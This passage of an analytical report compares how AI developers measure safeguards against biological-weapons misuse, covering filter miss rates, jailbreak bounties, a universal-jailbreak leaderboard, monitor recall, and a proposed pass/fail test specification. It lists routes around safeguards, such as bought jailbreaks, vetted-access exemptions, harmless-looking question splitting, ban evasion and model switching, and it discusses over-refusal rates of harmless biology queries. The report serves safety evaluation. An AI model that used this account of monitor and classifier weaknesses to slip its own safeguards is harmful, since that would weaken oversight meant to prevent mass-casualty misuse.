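The 3% miss rate is within the 1-in-20 limit even if Grok 4.1 answers every request the filter misses. Under these attacks, the filter misses 20% of biology requests, though the model's refusal training may still block some of them. To stay within the limit, Grok 4.1 would have to refuse more than three-quarters of the requests the filter misses. It may well not, since xAI trains Grok to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, and a technical question about a pathogen may show no such intent.

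xAI kept the 1-in-20 limit unchanged in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the earlier framework in December, but then stopped publishing the filter's miss rates. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says only that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted knowledge.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August 2026, again included figures for biology. Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of the dangerous biology queries in an internal test set, and Grok 4.6 refused 100%. The set also contains harmless queries, so xAI could have calculated a false-positive rate, but it reported only recall. For hacking, it reported both compliance and false refusals. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of dual-use requests and refused no harmless ones.

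The card's jailbreak results cover many kinds of harm and vary by test. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, the success rate fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on xAI's standard set but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. xAI now says the filters run on "some deployment surfaces", whereas in 2025 they ran on all of its products. It is unclear whether the filters were on when Grok 4.6 scored 100%.

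### Google DeepMind's missing figure

Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without mitigations. It also sets lower alert thresholds to warn that a model may be close to those levels. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. A model at that level could significantly help a "low-resourced actor", substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

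Google DeepMind therefore added mitigations much like Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It described measures to prevent dangerous answers, limits on how fast people could use the model, offline monitoring with human review, and account bans. Red teams tested the mitigations, including against universal jailbreaks. The company then wrote an internal safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. An internal council reviewed it before launch.

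The card has no block rate, recall, count of jailbreaks or hours of red-teaming for these mitigations. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post comparing four developers, criticized Google DeepMind for not even specifying that it used classifiers to block harmful outputs. The closest thing to a measure of false positives is a 9.9-point fall from Gemini 2.5 Pro's instruction-following score, which counts refusals of harmless requests as failures. But the score covers all subjects, so it doesn't show how often the CBRN mitigations blocked harmless requests from biologists.

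By November Google DeepMind had changed its assessment. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that further analysis confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it scored higher than Deep Think on a benchmark of practical biology skills and about the same on virology. Much of the change comes from a revised framework, in which the critical level now requires enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind considers this definition better calibrated to the real world.

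Google DeepMind's experts gave some support to its view, finding Gemini 3 Pro's answers generally accurate but less detailed than an attacker with few resources would need. The company kept CBRN mitigations in place as a precaution, but again gave no figure for their effectiveness. The missing figure matters more for Deep Think, because the case for releasing it in August depended on the mitigations. The case for releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November depended mainly on the model not being dangerous enough to require them.

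### The figures side by side

The table covers the main results from 2025, plus xAI's from 2026. "Unguarded detail" means the detail in an average answer from a model without safeguards.

| Developer | Figure | Layer tested | Who attacked | Denominator | Pass mark | System | False-positive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.4% of attacks succeeded | Refusal training and classifiers | Synthetic attacks | Up to about 10,000 prompts | A quarter of unguarded detail | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chemical weapons | 0.38 points more refusals |
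| Anthropic | 99.7% blocked | Classifiers | Known transformations | About 10,000 variants of 25 questions | Prompt or answer blocked | Release candidate for Claude Opus 4 | Not published with the result |
| Anthropic | No universal jailbreak | Refusal training and classifiers | 183 active bounty participants | 4,720 hours | Half of unguarded detail on ten questions | Prototype | About 44% of traffic refused |
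| Anthropic | Four participants answered everything | Refusal training and classifiers | The public | 3,700 hours | 42% to 91% of unguarded detail on eight questions | February 2025 challenge | Apparently far below 44% |
| OpenAI | 96.0% recall | Topical classifier | Nobody | Number of items not published | Labelled as biology | ChatGPT agent, reused for GPT-5 | 26% of flags wrong |
| OpenAI | 83.8% recall | Reasoning monitor | Stored jailbreaks and borderline cases | Number of items not published | Labelled by experts as content to block | ChatGPT agent, reused for GPT-5 | 35% of flags wrong |
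| OpenAI | 0.98% of attempts succeeded | Model with some blocking | Gray Swan participants | 28,367 attempts | Graded as harmful | GPT-5 before launch | Not published |
| OpenAI | One jailbreak beat every layer | All layers except bans | AISI, with inside information | Hours not published | No flag and no loss of quality | GPT-5 before launch | Not published |
| xAI | 3% missed | Input filter | Nobody | Number of prompts not published | Filter refuses | Grok 4.1 | Not published |
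| xAI | 20% missed | Input filter | Prompt injections | Number of prompts not published | Filter refuses | Grok 4.1 | Not published |
| xAI | 100% recall | Refusals; use of filters unclear | Nobody | Number of queries not published | Request refused | Grok 4.6 | Not published |
| Google DeepMind | None published | – | Red teams | – | – | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro | No separate figure |

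Only Anthropic published refusal rates on ordinary traffic. OpenAI's false-positive figures come from its test sets.

xAI's filter missed 20% of adversarial biology requests, while attackers succeeded in 0.98% of their attempts on GPT-5. These two figures alone do not establish that OpenAI's safeguards were 20 times better.

But the 20% measures only Grok 4.1's filter. If the model itself refused 90% of the requests that the filter missed, only 2% of the attacks would get an answer. The 0.98% is a success rate per attempt, and Gray Swan's participants could keep trying. Someone who made 50 independent attempts at a question, each with a 0.98% chance of success, would have a 39% chance of getting an answer.

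On these invented assumptions, the figures would be 2% for xAI and 39% for OpenAI, so xAI would appear far ahead. This comparison is no fairer, because it gives one attacker a single try and the other 50. Given the published figures, either company could have had the stronger safeguards.

### Towards a common test

Most proposals so far would standardise how developers report their tests, not the tests themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from early 2025, has five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, documents the evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and plans are sufficient. The institute also published a template of questions. Using both would make reports much easier to read together, but each developer would still choose its own requirement and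 tests, so two companies could follow every step and publish figures as hard to compare as those in the table.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should disclose about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, after finding little consistency between their reports. A similar standard for safeguards would need different disclosures, such as the hours attackers spent and the refusal rate at the same settings.

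The closest thing to a common test comes from FAR.AI, which had earlier red-teamed OpenAI's 2025 launches. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of attack on four developers' models in July 2026. They built jailbreaks from 67 components, most adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

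| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These totals would badly mislead someone interested only in biological weapons. None of the 385 expert-guided jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 was universal in biology, whereas its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had ten that were. xAI's safeguards for biology therefore seem to have improved while those for other subjects remained weak. The 97.9% recall that xAI reported for Grok 4.5 is consistent with this.

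The results also show why a common test has to fix the attackers' skill and effort. For Grok 4.5, universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert-guided ones. If one developer published a figure for random combinations and another published one for expert-guided combinations, readers could mistake a difference in attackers for a twelvefold difference in safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that red-teamers should have at least the access and resources expected of a novice attacker. A comparison between companies would also need an upper limit, such as a fixed number of hours or budget.

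Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful. They use the test to define a "Minimal Standard", under which none of these readily available jailbreaks should work reliably. They argue that a model that fails is easy to jailbreak in ways other companies already know how to prevent, but that a model that passes is not necessarily secure. For example, the test found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, but AISI developed a jailbreak for it within hours.

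Developers would also have to use the same threshold for a successful attack. An attack that works on six of eight questions is a "high-risk vulnerability" in Anthropic's 2026 bounty, but it would not count as universal under a rule that requires more than 75%, because six of eight is exactly 75%. Developers would also have to agree on how much detail counts as an answer to each question. Anthropic's own tests have required anywhere from 25% to 90% of the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

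Agreeing on the questions may be harder, because developers draw the line between acceptable and dangerous biology in different places. Each would probably do best on questions based on its own policy. An outside body would have to write the questions and keep most of them secret, because they are hazardous and developers could otherwise train on them. SecureBio has the expertise and has already worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, although that work could make it seem less independent.

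The last thing to fix is a refusal budget, a limit on how many harmless biology questions a model may refuse at the settings used for the attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 in July, but it tested the model before Anthropic relaxed the classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. That blocking can't explain the whole result, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 also yielded no universal jailbreaks. But Fable 5's biology result came with many more refusals of legitimate users' questions than the same result would today.

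## What the published figures do not measure

No launch figure counts the harmful answers that reached real users. Anthropic and OpenAI could calculate some of the missing quantities from their records, such as how often banned users return. Other quantities, such as how many capable people would try to make a weapon, are not in any company's records.

### Redacted reports

Both companies published shortened versions of internal documents. Anthropic says the full version of its ASL-3 safeguards report also contains proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that it may revise. OpenAI's published summary of its internal Safeguards Report also omits details that attackers could use. OpenAI's internal advisory group relied on the full report when it found the safeguards sufficient, so outsiders can't check that finding against the same evidence.

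Secrecy is harder to justify for totals, although a high number of successful jailbreaks in real traffic might encourage more people to try.

An outside reviewer can examine evidence that would be unsafe to publish. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the independent evaluator METR received a nonpublic document from Anthropic that included some internal monitoring results. That review concerned AI systems doing AI research, but the same arrangement could cover biological safeguards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but according to The Next Web, it had not done so by August 2026.

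### Harmful answers in real traffic

The most useful missing figure is the share of real harmful requests that the models answer. Testers measure block rates on prompts they choose themselves, and real attackers may ask for different things in different ways.

Anthropic had the means to estimate this share. At launch, it said its offline monitoring could assess how often users breached the real-time classifiers, within limits set by privacy and data retention. It also planned to measure how many breaches the monitors caught in its bug bounty, where it would know which attacks had succeeded. For example, if the monitors caught 80% of the known breaches in the bounty and found 20 in a month of ordinary traffic, Anthropic could estimate that about 25 had occurred that month. Anthropic published neither the catch rate nor the number of breaches found, and it has since made less use of offline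 monitoring.

Harmful answers are too rare for a developer to find by reading conversations at random. If 100 million conversations included 100 harmful answers, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing even one. The developer needs a second, more careful classifier to pick out the conversations worth reading. The developer can then insert known jailbreaks into the traffic to measure how many the second classifier misses.

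Anthropic later searched the contractors' chats that had bypassed its biology classifiers. Its model Claude Sonnet 5 screened every message the contractors had sent in 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 in full. A similar search of ordinary traffic would be a large step towards measuring a real miss rate. The contractor search does not provide that rate, because contractors are not typical users and Anthropic gave no estimate of how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 missed.

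Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's 2026 classifiers on a month of real traffic, but they measured only what the system would have refused. A harmful conversation that the classifiers missed would have looked the same in their results as a harmless one.

### Attempts and returning users

The number of harmful answers depends as much on the number of harmful attempts as on the miss rate. If safeguards miss 1% of attempts, 100 attempts a year would produce one harmful answer on average, and 100,000 attempts would produce 1,000.

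Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so the number of bans for biological misuse could be a handful or many thousands.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes five biological case studies. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that they involved researchers doing advanced work that could aid weapons development, and that Anthropic banned the accounts. McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research.

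These users do not resemble the novice that Anthropic's safeguards were designed to stop. But experts may be easier to notice because they ask more advanced questions, so five published cases can't show who attempts misuse most often. A yearly count of confirmed cases by users' apparent expertise would be better evidence on whether the threat model is right.

OpenAI has not published how often banned users return. Suppose a project needs 30 answers and OpenAI bans the user after every ten, so the user has to return twice. If each attempt to return has an 80% chance of success, 64% of users would get all 30 answers, compared with 4% if the chance is 20%.

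Company records would understate how often banned users return, because they include only those the company recognised. OpenAI could ask the red-teamers it banned in its enforcement test to return by any means open to an ordinary user, then publish how many it caught and how long that took.

### The version that was launched

Anthropic published no results from human attackers for the exact combination of classifiers and model that it launched in May 2025. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in its public challenge and tuned for fewer false positives, which would tend to make the launched system easier to bypass. Shortly before launch, Anthropic ran a private bounty on its new biology classifiers, but with Claude Sonnet 3.7 rather than Opus 4. Some attacks that failed because they were too convoluted for Sonnet 3.7 to follow might have worked on Opus 4.

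OpenAI's published figures probably understate how well its safeguards work, because the company patched many of the weaknesses that outside testers found in early versions. It published no figure for the improvement.

A developer could measure how consistently its safeguards work in deployment by running a fixed set of attacks against its live product every day, from ordinary accounts and on every platform where it offers the model. Anthropic says it regularly tests whether its safeguards work consistently across its products. It also sells Claude through other companies' platforms, where it uses the same classifiers but handles monitoring and repair somewhat differently. Its evidence that those versions meet the ASL-3 standard is confidential.

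Such tests help only if they cover every way of accessing the model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment did not consider the platforms its contractors used. One test question from a contractor's account would probably have shown that blocking was off. Anthropic later said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Weapons outside the classifiers' scope

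When Opus 4 launched, Anthropic's classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic's public challenge had been about chemical weapons, so the model had no classifiers in the area where Anthropic had the most published evidence from human attackers. At the time, Anthropic was considering whether to extend the classifiers to some other weapons, and its 2026 system covers all four kinds.

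OpenAI treated its models as High capability for both biology and chemistry. It says it screens for chemical risk, but the recall figures it published at launch cover only biology.

The gap matters because an attacker can choose which weapon to pursue. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against approaches it did not focus on, but considers those approaches less likely, based on its work with biosecurity experts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card lists developments that could alter the company's threat model, including changes in the number and regulation of cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers.

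A developer could measure coverage by asking cleared experts who had not seen its threat model to list dangerous projects. It could then safely publish the share of those projects that its classifiers recognise, while keeping the list itself secret.

### Routes that Anthropic considers unlikely

Anthropic's main concern is a public jailbreak. It also describes six other ways to get sustained help and calls each of them unlikely:

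- finding a secret jailbreak
- buying one
- exploiting a customer's exemption from the classifiers
- stealing the model
- using a copy that someone else stole
- asking questions that look harmless

Anthropic argues that a jailbreak sold on the black market would probably not stay secret unless the seller dealt only with people who kept quiet, and that the attacker would have to be one of those buyers and accept the extra risk of detection. It also considers theft of the model very hard for most attackers, although its ASL-3 security standard is not designed to stop the most capable state hackers.

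The reasons are plausible, but six unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. If each independently had a 3% chance of being open to a given attacker, the chance that at least one was open would be about 17%. Without rough probabilities for each route, readers can't tell whether public jailbreaks account for most of the danger.

### People with relaxed safeguards

Vetted access is one of those six routes. Anthropic monitors how vetted customers use the model and can switch the classifiers back on. OpenAI called the remaining risk from its planned programme "minimal". Neither company published the number of exempt customers at launch, how many people those customers employed, or how often it withdrew an exemption.

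The number of people matters because a company that vets an organisation does not necessarily vet its staff. Anthropic's contractors illustrate the risk, although they were outside the exemption programme. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, screened them, and many of these vendors could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

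Researchers could test a developer's vetting by applying for access on behalf of invented organisations and recording how many the developer approves. They could also arrange with a customer for one of its employees to send suspicious requests, and the developer would report how long it took to notice them.

### Short and harmless-looking conversations

Both companies assume that sustained help matters far more than help from a single conversation. Anthropic's classifiers are also meant to block dangerous short conversations, but the company is less confident in this protection.

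The same assumption supports Anthropic's conclusion that the gap on its contractor platforms was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. One of its reasons was that most of the conversations were short. But their length does not support that conclusion if a single afternoon with the model is enough to produce a useful plan.

A laboratory trial could test the assumption by giving one group of novices an unguarded model for an afternoon, a second group the same model for eight weeks, and a third only the internet. All three would work on the same harmless tasks. If the first group did nearly as well as the second, limiting long-term access would offer little protection.

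It is harder to study whether people can get dangerous help by splitting a project into harmless-looking questions. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to work because it designed its classifiers to block such attempts, but that does not show that the classifiers succeed. OpenAI relied on its one-hour novice quizzes. A better study would train a classifier to block help with a harmless laboratory project, then measure how much of the project people could complete by asking innocent-looking questions. Researchers could publish the full results because the project would not be dangerous.

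### How many people would try

Safeguards prevent harm only if they stop someone who could and would have used the model's help to cause it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate compares the present with a future in which AI teaches laboratory skills, helps plan attacks and has no further safeguards.

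| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Share of biology PhDs who would try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Share of science and engineering graduates who would try each year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% interval) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |

The estimated shares of people who would attempt misuse rest largely on judgement, and the risk estimate changes proportionally with them, so if they are all ten times too high, it is too. The number of capable people is also uncertain. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that variable biological data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard to measure what AI adds or to set a credible baseline.

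Counting attacks would take far too long to show whether safeguards work. Righetti assumes that about one attack in five starts an epidemic, so a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic implies about a 5% yearly chance of an attack. At that rate, there would be about a 77% chance of seeing no attack in five years, even without safeguards. Studies of past plots could narrow the estimate, as could developers' counts of users who showed both skill and harmful intent.

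### Switching to another model

An attacker blocked by one model can try another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that people running covert operations sometimes use different models at different stages of their work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can adapt open models in private, outside any regulation. Users can remove these models' refusal training, and no company can ban them.

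How much a model's safeguards reduce risk depends on the attacker's best alternative. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing a project with an unguarded model and a 1% chance with the guarded version. The safeguards seem to remove 90% of the risk. But if a freely available model would give the same attacker a 6% chance, they remove only 40%. The benefit could be even smaller if the attacker combines several models that each answer some of the questions.

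People can also switch between one company's models. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic launched alongside Opus 4, stayed under the older ASL-2 protections because Anthropic judged it much less capable in this area. In the misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found people using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but no malicious activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Those models' safeguards may have deterred people, or people may have chosen models that refused less. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

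An uplift trial could measure how much one developer's safeguards still achieve when people can switch to other models. It would compare a group given the guarded model and every public alternative, including open models, with a group given the same alternatives and an unguarded version of the developer's model. Researchers would have to repeat the trial as open models improved.

### A forecast by experts

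No study has measured the overall effect on risk, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

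| Scenario | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk and the protective measures remove 0.85, or about 89% of the increase. This is the closest available estimate of how much risk safeguards might remove, but the reduction can't be credited to jailbreak protection alone, because the measures also include a legal requirement for companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

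The AI safeguards in the scenario also include a rule that the most advanced models be closed, so that nobody can download them and remove the protections. No such rule was in force when Anthropic and OpenAI launched their models in 2025. The forecast therefore leaves out much of the chance that someone blocked by one model will switch to another, and one company's safeguards could reduce the risk by far less than forecast.

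Experts have also both underestimated and overestimated AI. Most thought AI would not match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Forecasters then overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial with 153 novices (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%.

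Together, these errors cast doubt on the 1.5% forecast. Models from mid-2025 had already met the forecast's condition, but the trial found no clear benefit for novices in the laboratory. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of their original estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The definition of such an outbreak included laboratory accidents, most of which chatbot safeguards would not prevent.

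A future survey could make the forecasts easier to connect to the published figures by having forecasters estimate the risk of a deliberate attack twice, first if an expert needs ten hours to find a universal jailbreak and then if an expert needs 1,000. Both estimates would assume that today's open models are still available.

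## Whether any of the figures could serve as a key control indicator

A key control indicator (KCI) must show whether the safeguards are good enough for a given model, under a rule written before the test. Anthropic and OpenAI did not use any of their 2025 figures that way. Some of the figures could serve as KCIs with large changes.

### What a usable indicator needs

Campos and colleagues give no checklist, but their description of KCIs implies six requirements:

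- A defined metric. It should capture the combined effect of the safeguards in a single number.
- A threshold fixed in advance. Developers should set it while planning a model, before the final training run, when a release date puts less pressure on them to weaken it.
- A link to a stated risk tolerance. A risk model splits a harmful scenario into steps and gives each a probability, and the estimated risk with safeguards must stay below the tolerance.
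- Measurement on the deployed system. Developers should keep monitoring the indicator after release.
- Repeatability. Outside parties should vet the test and be able to run their own.
- A consequence. A developer that misses the threshold stops development until it can meet it.

The paper gives few examples of actual thresholds. Its fictional hacking case concerns theft of the model. For misuse, it suggests a jailbreak benchmark score and a monthly count of jailbroken interactions, but gives no values for either. For models too dangerous for ordinary safeguards, it suggests the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a given accuracy, again without a value. Anyone who wants a KCI for biological safeguards therefore has to derive the number themselves.

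### Five candidates

The table applies the six requirements to five kinds of figure, as the developers and testers reported them.

| Candidate | Metric | Threshold set in advance | Link to a tolerance | Deployed system | Repeatable | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated block rate | Defined | None | Weak | Release candidate | Yes | None |
| Monitor recall | Defined, for one layer | 0.95, for the topical classifier only | Weak | Monitor only | Yes | None |
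| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Varies with attackers and pass mark | None | Possible through a risk model | Mostly earlier or unnamed systems | With difficulty | None |
| Share of days with a public jailbreak | Partly defined | Forecast of 1 day in 5–10, or less | Moderate | Yes | Only by waiting | Anthropic would "consider" remedies |
| Novice performance with safeguards on | Defined | 0.6 standard deviations in OpenAI's trial | Moderate | Yes, for ChatGPT agent | At high cost | None |

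A company can supply a threshold and a consequence simply by committing to them. The other four requirements depend more on the figure itself.

The automated block rate is the easiest figure to repeat and probably the easiest to game. A developer can raise it by adding variants of questions that its classifiers already recognise, by training on the techniques in the test, or by blocking more of everything. Scoring the number of questions that the most successful technique got the model to answer would be harder to game. The developer would then have to justify a limit, such as five questions out of 25, by showing that a novice would gain little from those five answers. The developer would also have to cap refusals of harmless questions at the same settings.

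xAI's rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries comes closest to a KCI of this kind, because it is a number set in advance as a condition of release. But xAI did not derive the 5% from a risk tolerance.

The right threshold for monitor recall depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose two flags trigger a human review and a novice sends 30 requests from one account. A monitor that catches 15% of those requests, at random, has about a 95% chance of triggering the review, and 15% is far below the 83.8% recall of OpenAI's reasoning monitor. However, the monitor would need 15% recall even against the best jailbreak an attacker can get, and a monitor that averages 83.8% could still miss every request that uses one particular jailbreak. A developer could also raise the reported recall without improving the monitor, by narrowing the definition of forbidden content or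 putting fewer difficult cases in the test set.

The share of days with a public jailbreak is the only candidate for which Anthropic published a numerical expectation at launch. If such jailbreaks were far more common than expected, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice and could "consider costly remediations", which is weaker than a commitment to act. The measure covers only "highly effective" jailbreaks, and Anthropic conceded that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak preserves enough of the model's ability to qualify. A developer can improve its figure by excluding borderline cases or by searching less thoroughly for jailbreaks.

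This measure also has to cover every way of accessing the model. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for contractors' chats for eleven months, as The Next Web reported, and a count of public jailbreaks would not have shown it. A usable version would count the days when the classifiers were down on any product and limit both the total and the longest single outage.

Novice performance is the closest of the five figures to real harm. The obvious way to game it is to run a small trial, find no significant difference and call that a pass. A proper test would require the upper confidence limit on the novices' improvement to fall below a fixed margin. If the safeguarded model truly gave no help, a trial would need about 35 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that any benefit is below 0.6 standard deviations. A margin of 0.3 would take about 138 per group,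 and Anthropic's trial had eight.

A developer would need to justify the margin, since even a small average benefit could matter if many people have access. The developer would also have to repeat the trial for new jailbreaks and new models, so the trial might work better as an annual check than as a check on every release.

### From hours of attack to risk

One advantage of expert hours over the other candidates is that researchers have published a method for turning them into an estimate of risk. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues imagine a developer trying to show that its AI assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm.

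The developer gives red-teamers a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. For each red-teamer, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. Answers earn partial credit, from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as an unguarded model gives.

The developer tests account bans separately because constant bans would slow the red-teamers and make the results erratic. In the main test, it tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their totals. To measure how much time to add, a second red team tries to get new accounts past identity checks.

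These results feed an "uplift model". For each scenario, the yearly risk is

a × L × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, L is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Experts estimate these quantities for a world without the assistant and for one with an unguarded assistant. Safeguards then shift p(t) to the right, because an attacker needs the same answers but has to spend extra time to get them. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

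Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker must find a universal jailbreak before starting, and that attackers give up at random after an invented average of 60 days. A delay of d days would then leave e^(−d/60) of the risk from the unguarded model. The winners of Anthropic's February 2025 challenge needed 50 hours on average, or about six working days. A delay of that length would remove only about 10% of the risk.

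If novices took ten times as long as those winners, the delay would be about 63 days and would remove about 65%. Most of the estimated protection in this example depends on assuming that novices are much slower than experts. AISI expects them to be far slower but gives no ratio.

Clymer and colleagues also used their model to examine how quickly a developer has to respond. They simulated attackers who start at different times, then had every safeguard fail at once. With their example settings, yearly risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers still needed time to use the AI model's help. A developer that fixed the safeguards or restricted access within one month would stay below the threshold. Anthropic's most difficult repairs take "weeks to months", so some would be too slow under those settings unless the company also restricted access.

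The paper describes the uplift model as a toy with "highly uncertain parameters". If a developer chooses cautious values for all of them, the model may raise false alarms and impose needless burdens. It also works poorly for attacks that need only a few answers, since the harm could happen before the developer responds.

Google DeepMind's researchers were more doubtful about converting red-teaming results into an estimate of risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. This is a fair objection to relying on the uplift model's output, but the model is still useful for finding out which assumptions a threshold depends on.

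### An example specification

If the risk tolerance is a 0.2% chance per year of a specified attack, and a model without safeguards would create a 1% chance, the safeguards must reduce the risk by at least 80%.

The specification below requires that no more than 10% of skilled attackers can find a universal jailbreak within 110 hours. In the worst case, that 10% find one immediately and everyone else needs just over 110 hours. If novices take ten times as long, most of them face a delay of about 138 working days, and the risk that remains is

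0.10 + 0.90 × e^(−138/60) ≈ 0.19.

The safeguards therefore remove about 81%, just enough to meet the tolerance.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The exact model, classifiers and settings on sale, reached through ordinary accounts |
| Questions | 20, written by outside biosecurity experts, kept secret and partly replaced each round |
| Pass mark for an answer | At least half the detail of an average unguarded answer, with an expert check for serious errors |
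| Universal jailbreak | One strategy that gets passing answers to at least 15 questions |
| Attackers | 29 people who have beaten similar safeguards before, chosen by an outside body, working separately |
| Effort | Up to 110 logged hours each, with time added for bans |
| Feedback | A grader's score, at most once every five minutes |
| Result required | No universal jailbreak |
| Refusal limit | No more than 5% of a fixed set of harmless biology questions refused |
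| If the system fails | No release, or restricted access within 30 days if the model is already public |
| Repeats | Every six months and after any major change to the safeguards |

The number 29 comes from the confidence bound. If 10% of skilled attackers could succeed, the chance that all 29 would fail is 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. So if all 29 fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of skilled attackers could succeed. To allow one success at the same confidence, the developer would need 46 attackers.

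This design counts people rather than pooled hours. It totals 3,190 hours, fewer than participants spent on Anthropic's February 2025 challenge. The attackers have to work separately because sharing ideas would make their results dependent. OpenAI's 19 biologists would not count as 19 independent tests because they swapped discoveries in a group chat.

Several of the other terms adapt proposals by Clymer and colleagues. They want attackers to hold no shares in the developer and to earn a bonus for success on top of their wages. They also consider three kinds of feedback: penalising wrong answers, allowing free submissions at a limited rate, and showing attackers the correct answers in advance. The first is the most realistic and the last is the most cautious. The five-minute limit is the middle option, which they use in their main example.

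A developer could still game this specification. It could lobby for less able attackers or a stricter pass mark, either of which would make every jailbreak take longer. It could also repeat the test until it passed by chance. A system exactly at the 10% limit would pass about one time in 20, but in ten attempts it would have about a 38% chance of passing at least once. The developer should therefore have to register every attempt beforehand and publish the result.

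The test can also fail systems that are good enough. A system that only 5% of skilled attackers could beat, half the permitted share, would still fail about 77% of the time. A larger test that allowed a few successful attacks would pass good systems more often, but it would cost more.

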